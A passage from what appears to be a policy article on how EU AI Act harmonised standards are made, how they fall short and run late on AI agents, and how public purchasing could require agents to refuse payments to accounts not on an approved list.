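2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
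4. Authorities then presume that a provider who meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

Such a text is called a harmonised standard. A provider can ignore it, but then has to show by other means that its system complies with the law. That is usually more expensive and less certain, so most companies will treat the standard as mandatory.

Only standards that complete this process give a presumption of conformity. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it is not among the AI Act drafts that Nannini and colleagues list, so a company could satisfy all its provisions without gaining the presumption. ETSI does have a formal role under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, for which it is drafting 17 harmonised standards on products such as browsers, firewalls and routers.

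Neither the AI Act nor the draft standards for it use "agent" as a legal category. This keeps the law from going out of date whenever the technology changes, but it leaves companies to work out how general rules apply to agents. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had given no specific guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

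The drafts are also late. By April 2026, only the standard on quality management had completed its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of the year, partly by publishing six delayed drafts directly after one successful vote. This saves time but removes a chance to correct mistakes. Since the duties for listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, the committee could use some of the extra year to check prEN 18282 against recent surveys of attacks on agents.

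Public purchasing is a quicker route because it needs no new law. A health ministry could buy booking agents only from suppliers whose payment service passes the test with unlisted accounts. A supplier that built the control for the ministry would probably offer it to other customers too.

From 1990, the US government required OSI protocols in much of its network purchasing. Few other buyers wanted them, TCP/IP products were cheaper and more widely available, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A government buying AI agents could avoid the same mistake by requiring an outcome, such as that agents refuse accounts not on an approved list, and letting suppliers choose the protocol. If it has to name a protocol, it could wait until at least two independent suppliers have products that work together and pass the same security test.
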